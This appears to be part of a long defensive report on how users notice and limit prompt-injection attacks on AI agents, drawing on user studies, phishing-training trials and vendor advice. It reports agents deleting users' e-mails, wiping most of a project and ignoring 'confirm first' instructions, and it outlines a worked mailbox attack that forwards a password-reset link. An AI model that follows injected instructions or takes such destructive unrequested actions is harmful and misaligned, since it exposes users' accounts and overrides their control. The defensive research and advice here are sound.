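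Only 24% of the first group saw the notice. One participant explained, "I didn't notice any risk alerts as I was more focused on solving problems." The repeated warning raised the share of tasks in which people perceived a risk from 8.6% to 20%. The dialog box raised it to 25% and raised correct identifications to 17.2%, but people still reported nothing unusual in three quarters of the tasks.

How much it helped depended on the task:

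| Task | What a participant could have checked | Perceived a risk with the opening notice | Perceived a risk with the dialog box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | An odd spelling in the letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | Whether the cited sources existed | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport | The competitor's real fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering e-mail | Messages that the agent had already deleted | 9.3% | 15% |

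Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Anyone can reread a letter once a dialog box has made them suspicious, but the e-mail attack erased its own traces. Some of the low rates therefore reflect a lack of visible evidence rather than inattention. The percentages in the last column are also rough. If the 60 people in that group were split evenly across the tasks, about 20 did each one, so 15% is three people.

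The dialog box also had an advantage it would not have in a real product, because every task contained a manipulation and participants never saw false alarms that could teach them to ignore it.

The stronger warnings also increased trust in agents among many of the people who missed the attack. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety", apparently taking it as evidence that the system was protecting them. Users of real assistants could easily make the same mistake, because visible safeguards make a product look safer whether or not they have caught anything.

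### Confidence, task focus and expertise

Before the tasks, about three quarters of participants said they often checked what AI systems produced, and about as many felt sure they could spot problems. Neither answer predicted how often they perceived a risk. Participants with high confidence perceived one in 8.0% of tasks and those with lower confidence in 8.9%, a difference easily explained by chance. The rates were nearly identical for people who said they checked often and people who didn't.

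The participants' comments suggest why. They concentrated on finishing the job and checked the AI's work only superficially. One looked only for simple errors and trusted the AI with the logic. Another checked the first few results and trusted the agent after that. Both are sensible ways to find an assistant's ordinary mistakes, which tend to be scattered through its work, but they are much less effective against an attacker who needs only one false item and can choose where to put it.

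People who trusted the agent less during a task noticed attacks far more often (23.2% compared with 7.0%). Li and colleagues treat low trust as a cause of noticing, but it could equally be a result, because participants rated their trust after the task, and anyone who had seen the agent do something strange would naturally give it a lower score.

The paper offers only thin evidence for its most striking claim, an "Expert's Paradox" in which people with technical expertise do worse than others. In the group with the opening notice, experts perceived a risk in 14 of 207 tasks and everyone else in 33 of 342. At the same rate as the others, experts would have noticed about 20, and a shortfall of six could easily be chance. The researchers also steered people with relevant backgrounds towards the medical and programming tasks, so the two groups weren't doing the same mix of tasks. There is stronger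 evidence for a difference by education, as people with a master's degree or doctorate perceived a risk in 4.6% of tasks, against 10.7% for those with less education. But education was one of ten factors the researchers tested, and the paper's text and tables give different p-values for the same comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

### Programmers who checked the wrong thing

In another experiment, skill helped. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write short Python programs with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. In two of them the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed an automatic check that explained the fault. In the other two the code had a silent defect, a mistake that passed the check. The researchers told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

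Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident about the programs they got wrong as about those they got right. The few beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the few advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

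In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running the program again or asking the agent to look over its work, so laziness doesn't explain the result. In 23 cases these checks were too general to reveal much. One program, for example, was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases participants produced evidence of a fault but didn't recognise it.

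Researchers, not attackers, planted these defects. The comparison with prompt injection is still useful, because a successful injection often produces finished work that looks right too. It also shows that a check has to test the sentence that matters. Asking an assistant to "double-check" a summary may not do that, though the user will probably feel safer.

Expertise helped in the Python study but apparently didn't in Li and colleagues' experiment. The results may not conflict, because programming skill is directly relevant to judging whether code does what it should, but has little to do with noticing an instruction hidden in a document the agent read. Both groups of experts were also small, with only seven advanced programmers in the Python study.

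### Watching an agent on a manipulative website

A user can also watch an agent while it works. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* with "dark patterns", website designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. They asked 22 people to complete eight tasks alone and to supervise OpenAI's Operator, an agent that clicks and types on websites, on eight others. Each of the 16 tasks contained a different dark pattern. For the supervised tasks, participants watched a recording, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

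People supervising the agent had better results than people working alone on ten of the dark patterns, the same results on four and worse results on two. For example, they avoided the pre-ticked box 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. Operator itself may explain part of the improvement, because when the researchers tested it on its own, it either avoided the dark pattern or stopped to ask the user in all 16 tasks.

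However, participants reported noticing dark patterns slightly less often when they supervised the agent. They said they hadn't noticed one in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. The difference is about a dozen tasks, too small to be strong evidence, but the interviews support it. People looked at whatever the agent was looking at. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

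So people avoided more manipulation even though they noticed no more of it, and perhaps less. Tang and colleagues attribute this to caution. Participants often abandoned a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This is encouraging for ordinary users, because stopping at the first surprise can work even if they don't correctly identify the problem. But it only works if the agent does something surprising, and an agent that follows an injection may appear to be doing exactly what its user asked.

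People can also notice a manipulation and assume it is normal. In *SusBench* (2025), researchers secretly added dark patterns to shopping websites and later asked 29 participants why there had been so many pop-ups, protection plans and special offers. Twenty-five thought the websites were responsible, because shopping sites usually look like that, and only four suspected the researchers. The 25 made a reasonable assumption, but attackers can exploit it by imitating ordinary advertising or security notices.

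### Why it is easier to compare two replies

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a far higher recognition rate in *The Siren Song of LLMs*. They interviewed 34 people about manipulative behaviour by chatbots, such as flattery, hidden advertising and posing as a professional. Each person saw 11 short scenarios with two possible chatbot replies, one manipulative and one that answered the same question neutrally. The paper reports that participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases (82.9%).

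That number is probably too high. In the same paper, participants recognised an average of about 7.5 of the 11 scenarios, or 68%, and this lower figure fits the counts for individual scenarios better. Thirty-one of the 34 participants objected when the chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep, but only 17 objected to excessive flattery. In another scenario, the chatbot congratulated a user on giving up prescribed medication, and one participant found the reply "heart-warming".

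Even 68% is many times the rate in Li and colleagues' experiment, and the set-up probably explains most of the gap. The interviewer asked directly whether either reply felt manipulative, so participants were looking for a problem, and they had no other work to do and lost nothing by raising a false alarm. Above all, they could see from the neutral reply what a good answer would have looked like. Advertising is easy to notice when one reply to a question about bedroom lighting lists three products with prices and the other doesn't.

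A user at work sees only one answer. The recruiter sees a ranking that puts a certain candidate first, but can't compare it with the one the tool would have produced without the hidden line. With both lists side by side, the recruiter would spot the difference in seconds.

| Study | People | What they were doing | How the researchers measured noticing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 303 | Office and everyday tasks with a compromised agent | An open question about anything unusual | Perceived a risk in 8.6% to 25% of tasks, depending on the warning |
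| Tang and colleagues | 22 | Supervising an agent on manipulative websites | A question after each task | Reported no dark pattern in 66% of tasks |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Programming with an agent | Whether the final program still had the defect | Fixed 39% of silent defects |
| Shi and colleagues | 34 | Comparing a manipulative reply with a neutral one | A direct question about manipulation | Recognised 82.9% by one count, 68% by another |

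The studies planted different things and counted different responses, so their rates can't be ranked. Only Li and colleagues used attacks on an agent. Still, the order is roughly what we would expect if recognition depends on how much help people get in knowing where to look.

### Would people do better or worse in everyday use?

These percentages don't give the chance that a particular user will notice a particular attack. There is good reason to think people might do better outside an experiment. Li and colleagues' participants were paid €9 an hour to work with strangers' CVs and an invented mailbox, and they lost nothing if the wrong candidate got the job. People handling their own e-mail know which suppliers they use and what they asked the agent to do. They may also see the consequences later, for example when a colleague asks about an e-mail they never wrote.

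Other differences suggest the opposite. Participants did three tasks in 40 minutes, and all three tasks went wrong in some way. An office worker may use an assistant for months without encountering an attack, and months of good results make careful checking feel pointless. Several of Li and colleagues' participants grew less careful within a single session. One of them, a teacher, had always believed in double- or triple-checking an AI's work, but decided after the tasks that "this was just fine".

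It isn't clear which of these effects is larger, but the experiments do indicate that a user's feeling of having checked is poor evidence that the work is sound. In both studies that measured confidence, it was almost uninformative. An employer who asks staff whether they would spot a manipulated summary will therefore learn how confident they are, which is little help in deciding how much protection they need.

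### Does practice with simulated attacks help?

Li and colleagues recommend training people on safe, simulated attacks, which they call a "security flight simulator". In the two groups with stronger warnings, over 90% of those who had perceived an attack said they would be more cautious with agents in future. But they said this at the end of the experiment, and nobody observed their later behaviour. There is reason to doubt that their stated caution would help, since people who had described themselves as careful beforehand were no better at noticing attacks. Those who perceived an attack had also started out with less trust in AI than the rest, so they were not the people who most needed training.

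*Looks Fine to Me* comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. More of their later checks tested what the program was supposed to do, though they didn't check more often. Every participant got feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

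What people learn from seeing an agent fail may not last. When a silent defect came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one trouble-free task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive. If the pattern holds, training could wear off before it is needed, because in everyday use a trainee would have many trouble-free tasks before the first real attack.

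### A field trial with 19,500 hospital employees

Phishing training offers the best evidence on what happens when an organisation tries to teach a whole workforce to notice deception. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a trial of this training at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. The trial lasted eight months in 2023, according to Dataconomy's *UC San Diego study questions phishing training impact* (2025). The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees and recorded who fell for them.

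The researchers looked at two kinds of training. One was the annual cybersecurity course that all staff had to take. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports no significant relationship between having taken it recently and falling for the e-mails. The other was embedded training, which gives employees anti-phishing advice as part of the simulated attacks. Two members of the team later presented the results at the Black Hat security conference. Witts's report from the conference, *Phishing Training Falls Short*, gives an overall reduction of just 1.7%.

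If that means percentage points, which is the more generous reading, training prevented 17 failures for every 1,000 simulated e-mails. A reduction of that size does little for people who receive many such messages. SC Media UK's *Research* reports that 56% of employees clicked at least one malicious link during the trial. The chance of clicking at least once in ten messages is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

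Here p is the chance of clicking on any one message, assumed to be the same for everyone. A p of 8% gives about 57%, close to the real result. Lowering p by 1.7 points, to 6.3%, still gives about 48%. This is only an illustration, because real employees and messages vary, but it shows why a small improvement per message doesn't protect an organisation that a single click can compromise.

The result was probably poor partly because few people studied the material. About 75% of employees spent a minute or less on the training, and a third closed the page without engaging with it, according to HR Dive. Mirian's conclusion was limited to training programmes "in their current form", and a course that people finished might do better. The trial also covered only one healthcare organisation, but its researchers recorded what thousands of people did at work, so it is much stronger evidence about training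 than a survey of intentions.

### What a trial on prompt injection would need

No trial of training against prompt injection seems to have been published, and we can't assume the phishing result applies to it. In some ways the task is harder for an assistant's user, because an indirect injection is often in text the user never sees, whereas a trained employee can examine a phishing e-mail. Teaching people to recognise suspicious wording wouldn't help in those cases. Training could instead teach habits that don't depend on noticing an attack, such as giving an agent narrower instructions, but the phishing trial doesn't show whether people would keep up those habits.

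In a convincing trial, researchers would randomly assign employees to a course or to no course and wait several weeks. They would then observe the employees doing their normal work with an assistant that the researchers had occasionally manipulated. Most of the work would have to be free of attacks, because people behave differently when attacks are rare and because a course that merely made them suspicious of everything would otherwise look like a success. The researchers would need to count false alarms and the time spent on them as carefully as the attacks that employees caught.

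## What should a user refuse, and why does refusing help?

Misleading a model is usually just the first step in an attack. The attacker still needs the tool to send something out, delete something or make a payment, or needs the user to click a link or believe a false claim. A user who refuses this further step can prevent the harm, often without knowing there was an attack. This matters because few people in Li and colleagues' experiment noticed that their agent was compromised.

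A user refusal is a decision, made while using the assistant, not to paste, click, approve or disclose something. It differs from a model refusal, in which the model declines a request. Choices the user makes beforehand, such as which accounts to connect, can prevent even more harm because they limit what a misled model can do.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns users about agents that combine three things:

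1. access to private data, such as the user's files or mailbox
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
3. a way to send data out, such as e-mail or a web request.

An e-mail assistant often meets all three conditions, because it can read the user's mail, anyone can write to it, and it can send replies. Willison imagines a message that asks the assistant to forward the user's password-reset e-mails to a stranger and then delete them. A complete attack could go like this:

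1. The attacker sends the user an e-mail that contains the instruction.
2. The attacker tells an online shop that they have forgotten the user's password, and the shop e-mails a reset link to the user.
3. The user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, so both messages enter the context.
4. The model follows the attacker's instruction, and the assistant forwards the reset link and deletes the shop's message.
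5. The attacker uses the link to choose a new password and takes over the account.

If the assistant can write drafts but can't send them, the instruction may mislead the model just as thoroughly, but the reset link stays in the mailbox. The theft fails even if the user never learns about the hostile e-mail.

Removing the private data also works. If the user connects the assistant only to a separate address for newsletters, the shop's message goes to a mailbox that the assistant can't open. Untrusted content is the hardest of the three to remove from e-mail. Some products may let the user restrict the assistant to messages from colleagues, but colleagues also forward messages from outsiders.

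Stolen data can leave an assistant by routes that aren't obvious. Willison points out that a tool can pass on data by loading an image from the attacker's server, or by showing the user a link that sends the data when clicked. In Adversa AI's demonstration, Grok leaked a conversation without an e-mail account because it could open web addresses. Switching off outgoing mail is therefore only a partial fix if the assistant can still open any web address a stranger suggests.

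Which condition to give up depends on the task. An e-mail assistant needs access to the mailbox, but most people can press "send" themselves. They still have to check the recipient and the text, since a draft sent unread can also leak private data. Someone researching a holiday needs the open web but not their private files, and someone asking questions about their own contracts can usually do without the web.

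Users can create the dangerous combination by accident. Many assistants accept connectors, which link them to other services, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. One connector might open the user's notes, another search the web, and a third post messages. Each seems reasonable on its own, but together they meet all three conditions. Sometimes a single connector meets all three. Willison cites a connector for GitHub, a website where programmers store code. The connector could read public comments from strangers, open the user's private projects and publish changes.

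According to Willison, companies have promptly fixed almost all of the thefts that researchers have demonstrated on commercial products, usually by blocking the route the attacker used to get the data out. They can't do that for a combination of tools the user has assembled.

Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick an agent with all three features, which now looks too strong for some products. Anthropic reports in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that, in its latest tests of its browser agent with safeguards on, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it calls prompt injection a moving target. Removing one of the three features prevents the theft even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

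### Harm without theft

An attacker can destroy data without having a way to send it out. Before the 2025 pilot of its browser agent, Anthropic tested an e-mail that posed as an employer's request to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene". While processing the inbox, Claude deleted the user's e-mails without asking for confirmation. The company has since added defences, but blocking outgoing mail would not have prevented this harm, because the attack needed only untrusted content and an assistant with the power to delete.

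Lecture slides from UT Austin, which credit OpenAI with the idea, describe every attack as connecting a source that a stranger can influence to a "sink", anything that can change or disclose data. A user can apply this to any tool by asking what outsiders can put into it and what it can then change, delete or send.

An attack can sometimes succeed without the tool taking any action, because the user acts on its answer. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits got a browser agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, once with a PDF and once with a text posted on GitHub. Most readers would catch that mistake, but they would be much less likely to catch a wrong account number in an invoice summary.

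### Habits that limit the damage

Staying logged out is one of the simplest ways to keep private data away from a browser agent. An agent in a logged-in browser can use every site where the user has an open session, including sites unrelated to the task. OpenAI recommends the logged-out mode of its Atlas browser for tasks such as holiday research. If a malicious hotel page contains an instruction to search the user's mailbox, the agent can't read the mail because it isn't logged in.

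When a task does require a login, a user can set up a separate browser profile, with its own logins and history, and sign in only to the site the task needs. Anthropic gives another reason to use a separate profile. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, so anything visible there becomes part of the conversation, even if the user didn't mean to share it.

The same reasoning applies to connectors, so a user can connect an account when a task needs it and disconnect it afterwards. The main email account deserves the most caution, because anyone who can read the password-reset messages sent there may be able to take over many other accounts.

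Passwords, one-time codes and card numbers don't belong in a chat. Whatever the user types stays in the assistant's context, so a malicious instruction on a page the assistant opens half an hour later can still trick it into revealing them. If a service needs a login, the user can enter it on the service's own page or let a password manager fill it in.

Users should also refuse to click a login link in an assistant's reply, however genuine it looks. Someone who always opens the account from a bookmark avoids traps like the false device alert in Permiso's demonstration, and can still respond to a real alert.

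Refusing to paste an unexplained prompt keeps the user from putting an attacker's text into the chat. The user can refuse simply because a stranger wrote the prompt and the user can't say what each part is for, without having to work out whether it is hostile.

A narrow task makes an unrequested action easier to spot and makes it harder for an attacker to disguise a request in an e-mail as part of the job. It also helps software such as Anthropic's classifier, which compares each action with the original request. But a narrow task doesn't remove any of the agent's abilities, so an agent with access to the mailbox can still follow a stranger's order to forward its contents.

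The last habit is to check important claims outside the chat. If a summary says that a supplier has changed its bank details, an employee can ring the supplier on a number already in the company's records. Taking the number from the same e-mail, or asking the assistant for it, would let the attacker control the check. The call works just as well against ordinary invoice fraud that involves no AI.

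### How the published advice compares

OpenAI and Anthropic publish advice for people who use their agents. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises individuals and businesses on AI tools in general. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also published interim advice on agents, but for organisations.

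| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Only the data that the task needs, and logged-out mode where possible | A separate browser profile without banking, health or government accounts | The fewest possible permissions for tools and connectors |
| Instructions | Explicit and specific | Specific, starting with simple tasks | Clear rules on what data people may put in prompts |
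| Permission requests | Check the details before confirming | Check proposed actions, especially on new websites | Human approval for high-risk actions, such as sending e-mail outside the organisation |
| Use of the answers | No specific advice | No specific advice | Treat them as untrusted |

All three tell users to limit access, which is the advice with the clearest mechanism. Anthropic goes furthest, strongly advising against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information or access work accounts with sensitive company data. That list is sensible, but it conflicts with how Anthropic promotes the agent, which is as a way to work with internal dashboards and vendor portals through the user's existing logins. Many of those dashboards and portals contain the kind of data that the help page tells people to avoid. The help page also makes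 users responsible for everything the agent does in their browser.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's advice pays more attention to what happens after the user reads an answer. It compares AI replies to advice from the internet and recommends checking an urgent message through a trusted channel, such as a known phone number. Its tip to watch for prompts that mention ignoring instructions or entering a debug mode is less useful. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through plausible requests. Such attacks needn't contain any of those phrases.

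OpenAI admits that its tips may not prevent every injection. None of the three gives evidence that people follow its advice. The advice on permission requests is easiest to test, because researchers can show people a set of requests and count their mistakes.

### A harmless request that completes a forbidden task

A permission request normally describes only the agent's next action, which may look fine even when the whole task has gone wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

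The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and expects a report, so everything in the request matches the task. But the file contains rows the user wanted to withhold. To discover this, the user would have to open the file or go through the agent's earlier steps, because even a careful reading of the request wouldn't reveal it.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval request would help by giving each of 80 volunteers one of four versions. Each person approved or denied 12 actions, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions. The first version had a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third added the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the third but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. In the invoice case, it showed that the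 agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
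| The same facts, with their combined effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

With a conventional request, people approved more than half of the unsafe actions, even though judging requests was all they had to do. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information, and the gain from organising it better is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimate that the fourth version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log. But the 95% credible interval, which under their model has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

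The fourth version, which was the best, also did no better than the log when an unsafe action depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with each. The study assumed that the displayed effect was always correct. In a separate test, the monitoring software that would have to work out the effect detected 89.2% of violations, so a real user would sometimes see a reassuring display for an unsafe action.

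Legitimate approvals fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The drop is only seven decisions, so it could be chance, but when attacks are rare, even a small rise in wrong refusals can mean far more of them than attacks stopped. If 1 request in 1,000 were unsafe (an invented rate) and people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the fourth version would cause about 190 extra refusals of legitimate actions for every unsafe action it stopped. Reading the longer requests would also take roughly 15 extra hours per unsafe action stopped.

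People might accept that tradeoff for bank transfers, but not each time an agent opens a folder. They would probably also behave differently if nearly all requests were legitimate. The study can't settle this, because half of its actions were unsafe and each version had only 20 participants, all unpaid volunteers from social media.

A user can still apply the idea behind the better displays. Before approving an important action, they can reread their own instruction, check the exact recipient or target, and open any file that is about to be sent. In the invoice case, a glance at report.csv would probably be enough, because a list of rows is easy to tell apart from a few totals. If the user can't tell what an action will do, denying it usually causes only a delay, while approving it may cause irreversible damage.

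### What happens after the hundredth request

These checks take effort, and people put in less of it when requests keep coming, a problem known as approval fatigue. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing files. The title refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without asking. Most reports described actual harm, and the rest demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that could lead to harm.

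User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act automatically, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but the user is approving whatever code the script contains. In one case, a user switched off protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

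Only 21 of the reports involved prompt injection. Far more involved ordinary errors, such as an agent deleting files that the user had asked it to archive, so permission requests are worth reading even when no attacker is involved. But these numbers don't show how often agents cause damage or how often careful reading prevents it, because people post about disasters and rarely about requests they correctly denied. Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, which is a good reason to focus on requests to delete or overwrite data.

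Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that careful review defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

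Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. This is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were reasonable. The admissions in the survey are stronger evidence, and may understate the problem because people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

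Fatigue doesn't affect every request equally. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Focusing on these requests is sensible, but it would not catch the invoice file, because the user expects the agent to send it.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agents relied on approval during the task. They argue that people have to stay involved because only users know what they want, but that constant requests turn them into "OK-button machines". They also warn that the "always allow" button saves clicks but widens the agent's access a little each time, and nothing narrows it again. This is a position paper, and the popularity of permission requests among developers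 doesn't show that the requests work. The warning about "always allow" is still convincing, because a user who grants it for one harmless action also grants it for later actions they haven't seen.

Some providers have responded by asking users for approval less often. Anthropic now makes automatic approval the default in one version of its browser agent, though users can switch back to approving every action. Users may pay more attention to each request when there are fewer, but they can't refuse an action the software never shows them.

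### Why "ask me first" is a weak rule

Rules set in advance seem to avoid fatigue, because the user decides once, without pressure to finish a task. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

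One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model handled some actions automatically and left the rest for participants to decide, including all seven unnecessary actions. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The group with rules blocked the fewest unnecessary actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for the group with the model. After adjustment, the gap between the rules group and those who decided on every action was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The smaller gap between the rules group and the group with the model could be due to chance.

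The rules people chose explain much of this. They picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent made its request. They then approved 133 of the 199 unnecessary actions they were asked about. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unnecessary actions they covered. None of the day's tasks required reading private information, so participants could have chosen "never" for that category without interfering with any task, but only 10 of 35 did. However, they didn't know in advance what the agent would need.

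This study had no attacker, and some of the approvals were probably not mistakes. For example, most people in every group let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. The study measured how readily people let an agent exceed its task, but not how often they would approve a theft. The session took only about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, so the people who judged every action had little time to tire of it, and their advantage might disappear after a month.

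A "never" rule also has to be a setting that the software enforces. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which a model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of them, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context during a long session. Typing "never delete anything" into a chat is worth doing, but withdrawing the agent's permission to delete is much safer.

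### Which refusals work without detecting an attack?

Refusing can stop an attack the user hasn't noticed if they refuse in every case, hostile or not. If they have to pick out the hostile cases, the protection depends on their judgement, which the experiments give little reason to rely on.

| Refusal | Does it work if the user notices nothing? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving an account disconnected or logged out | Yes | The tool misuses data that it can still reach |
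| Keeping passwords and codes out of the chat | Yes | The tool finds them in a file or mailbox |
| Switching off sending, deleting or paying | Yes, if the software enforces it | Data leaves by another route, or the answer is false |
| Opening login pages only from a bookmark | Yes | A false message asks for something other than a login |
| Ringing a known number before changing payment details | Yes, if the user does it every time | A false claim seems too minor to check |
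| Not pasting prompts from strangers | Yes, for text the user would have pasted | The attack arrives in a file or web page |
| Giving narrow instructions | Partly | The model follows the attacker anyway |
| Denying a suspicious permission request | No | The request looks normal |

Refusals that work even when nobody notices the attack can still fail if people make exceptions. An attacker can supply a reason for one, such as that the supplier is travelling and can't take calls. An employee who considers whether the reason is good enough is relying on judgement again. It is safer to delay the payment until somebody answers the known number.

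The recruiter with the mailbox agent needs both kinds of refusal. If the agent can't send e-mail or open outside addresses, a hidden line in a CV can't make it pass the other applicants' details to a stranger. But the line can still mislead the model into ranking the wrong candidate first. The recruiter therefore has to refuse to rely on the ranking alone and read the CVs, including some that the tool ranked low, before deciding whom to interview.

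## What should a user do after a suspected attack?

Users sometimes discover an attack only after it has worked, for example when they find a message in their sent folder that they never asked an agent to write. Recovery means stopping the attack, removing what it left behind and limiting the damage. Most of the steps are the same as for any hacked account, but there are also new places to check, because an assistant can store a false memory or run a task while the user is asleep.

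### Eight steps, in order

1. Stop the task. An agent that is still running can do more damage while its user investigates.
2. Disconnect the accounts the tool can use, starting with e-mail. A misled model can't forward messages from a mailbox it can't open.
3. Save the conversation and the file or page that may have caused the problem. The file must stay out of every assistant, because opening it there puts the hostile text back into a context.
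4. Tell the responsible person, who at work is usually someone in IT or security. They may have logs that the user can't see, and they can warn colleagues who received the same file.
5. Find out what the tool sent, changed, bought or shared, since this determines how much repair is necessary.
6. Remove false memories and unknown scheduled tasks, which could revive the attack later.
7. End open sessions, revoke access tokens and change exposed passwords. An access token is a digital key that lets an app into an account without the password.
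8. Recheck any decision that relied on the tool's output. Cleaning up the tool doesn't correct a payment or a shortlist.

Security teams usually copy the evidence before they contain an incident, as the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) tells them to. This order suits a company whose containment measures may wipe a memory or replace a model. A ChatGPT user loses little by disconnecting an app first because, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, this doesn't automatically delete conversations, files or memories. Deleting a false memory does destroy evidence, so the user should screenshot it first.

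The exact wording of a strange reply is worth saving too. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a model generally won't produce the same output twice, even from the same input, so a screenshot may be the only record.

Reporting the incident by phone is safer than emailing from a mailbox the attacker might be reading. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) advises organisations to consider a second communication channel outside their own systems for this kind of emergency. The user also shouldn't forward the suspicious file to a colleague, because the colleague's assistant might read it.

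### Where these steps come from

Advice on recovering from prompt injection is based mostly on expert judgement. A panel of experts wrote OWASP's guide to complement existing incident response, and the Coalition for Secure AI's guidance builds on NIST's general framework. OpenAI's help pages explain what each control does, but they don't report trials of people using the controls to clean up after an attack. The demonstrations of planted memories don't measure how well people remove such memories either.

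National agencies wrote the older advice on passwords, sessions and forwarding rules for accounts that a criminal has broken into. It applies less directly when an AI agent has misused access that its user gave it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's page on prompt injection lists controls and logging but no recovery steps, so readers have to use the steps in its advice on hacked e-mail.

### Cutting off accounts and attackers

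To disconnect an account in ChatGPT, the user opens Settings and then Apps or Plugins, chooses the app, and selects Disconnect. This stops future access through that account only. Other connections, such as a second mailbox or one managed by an employer's administrator, can remain active.

Changing an app's permissions, for example to "Always ask", is not enough. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that this doesn't revoke access already granted. The e-mail provider may have its own page for unlinking apps, and it makes sense to remove the assistant there as well. Changing the mailbox password may not lock the assistant out, because a connected app normally gets in with a token rather than the password.

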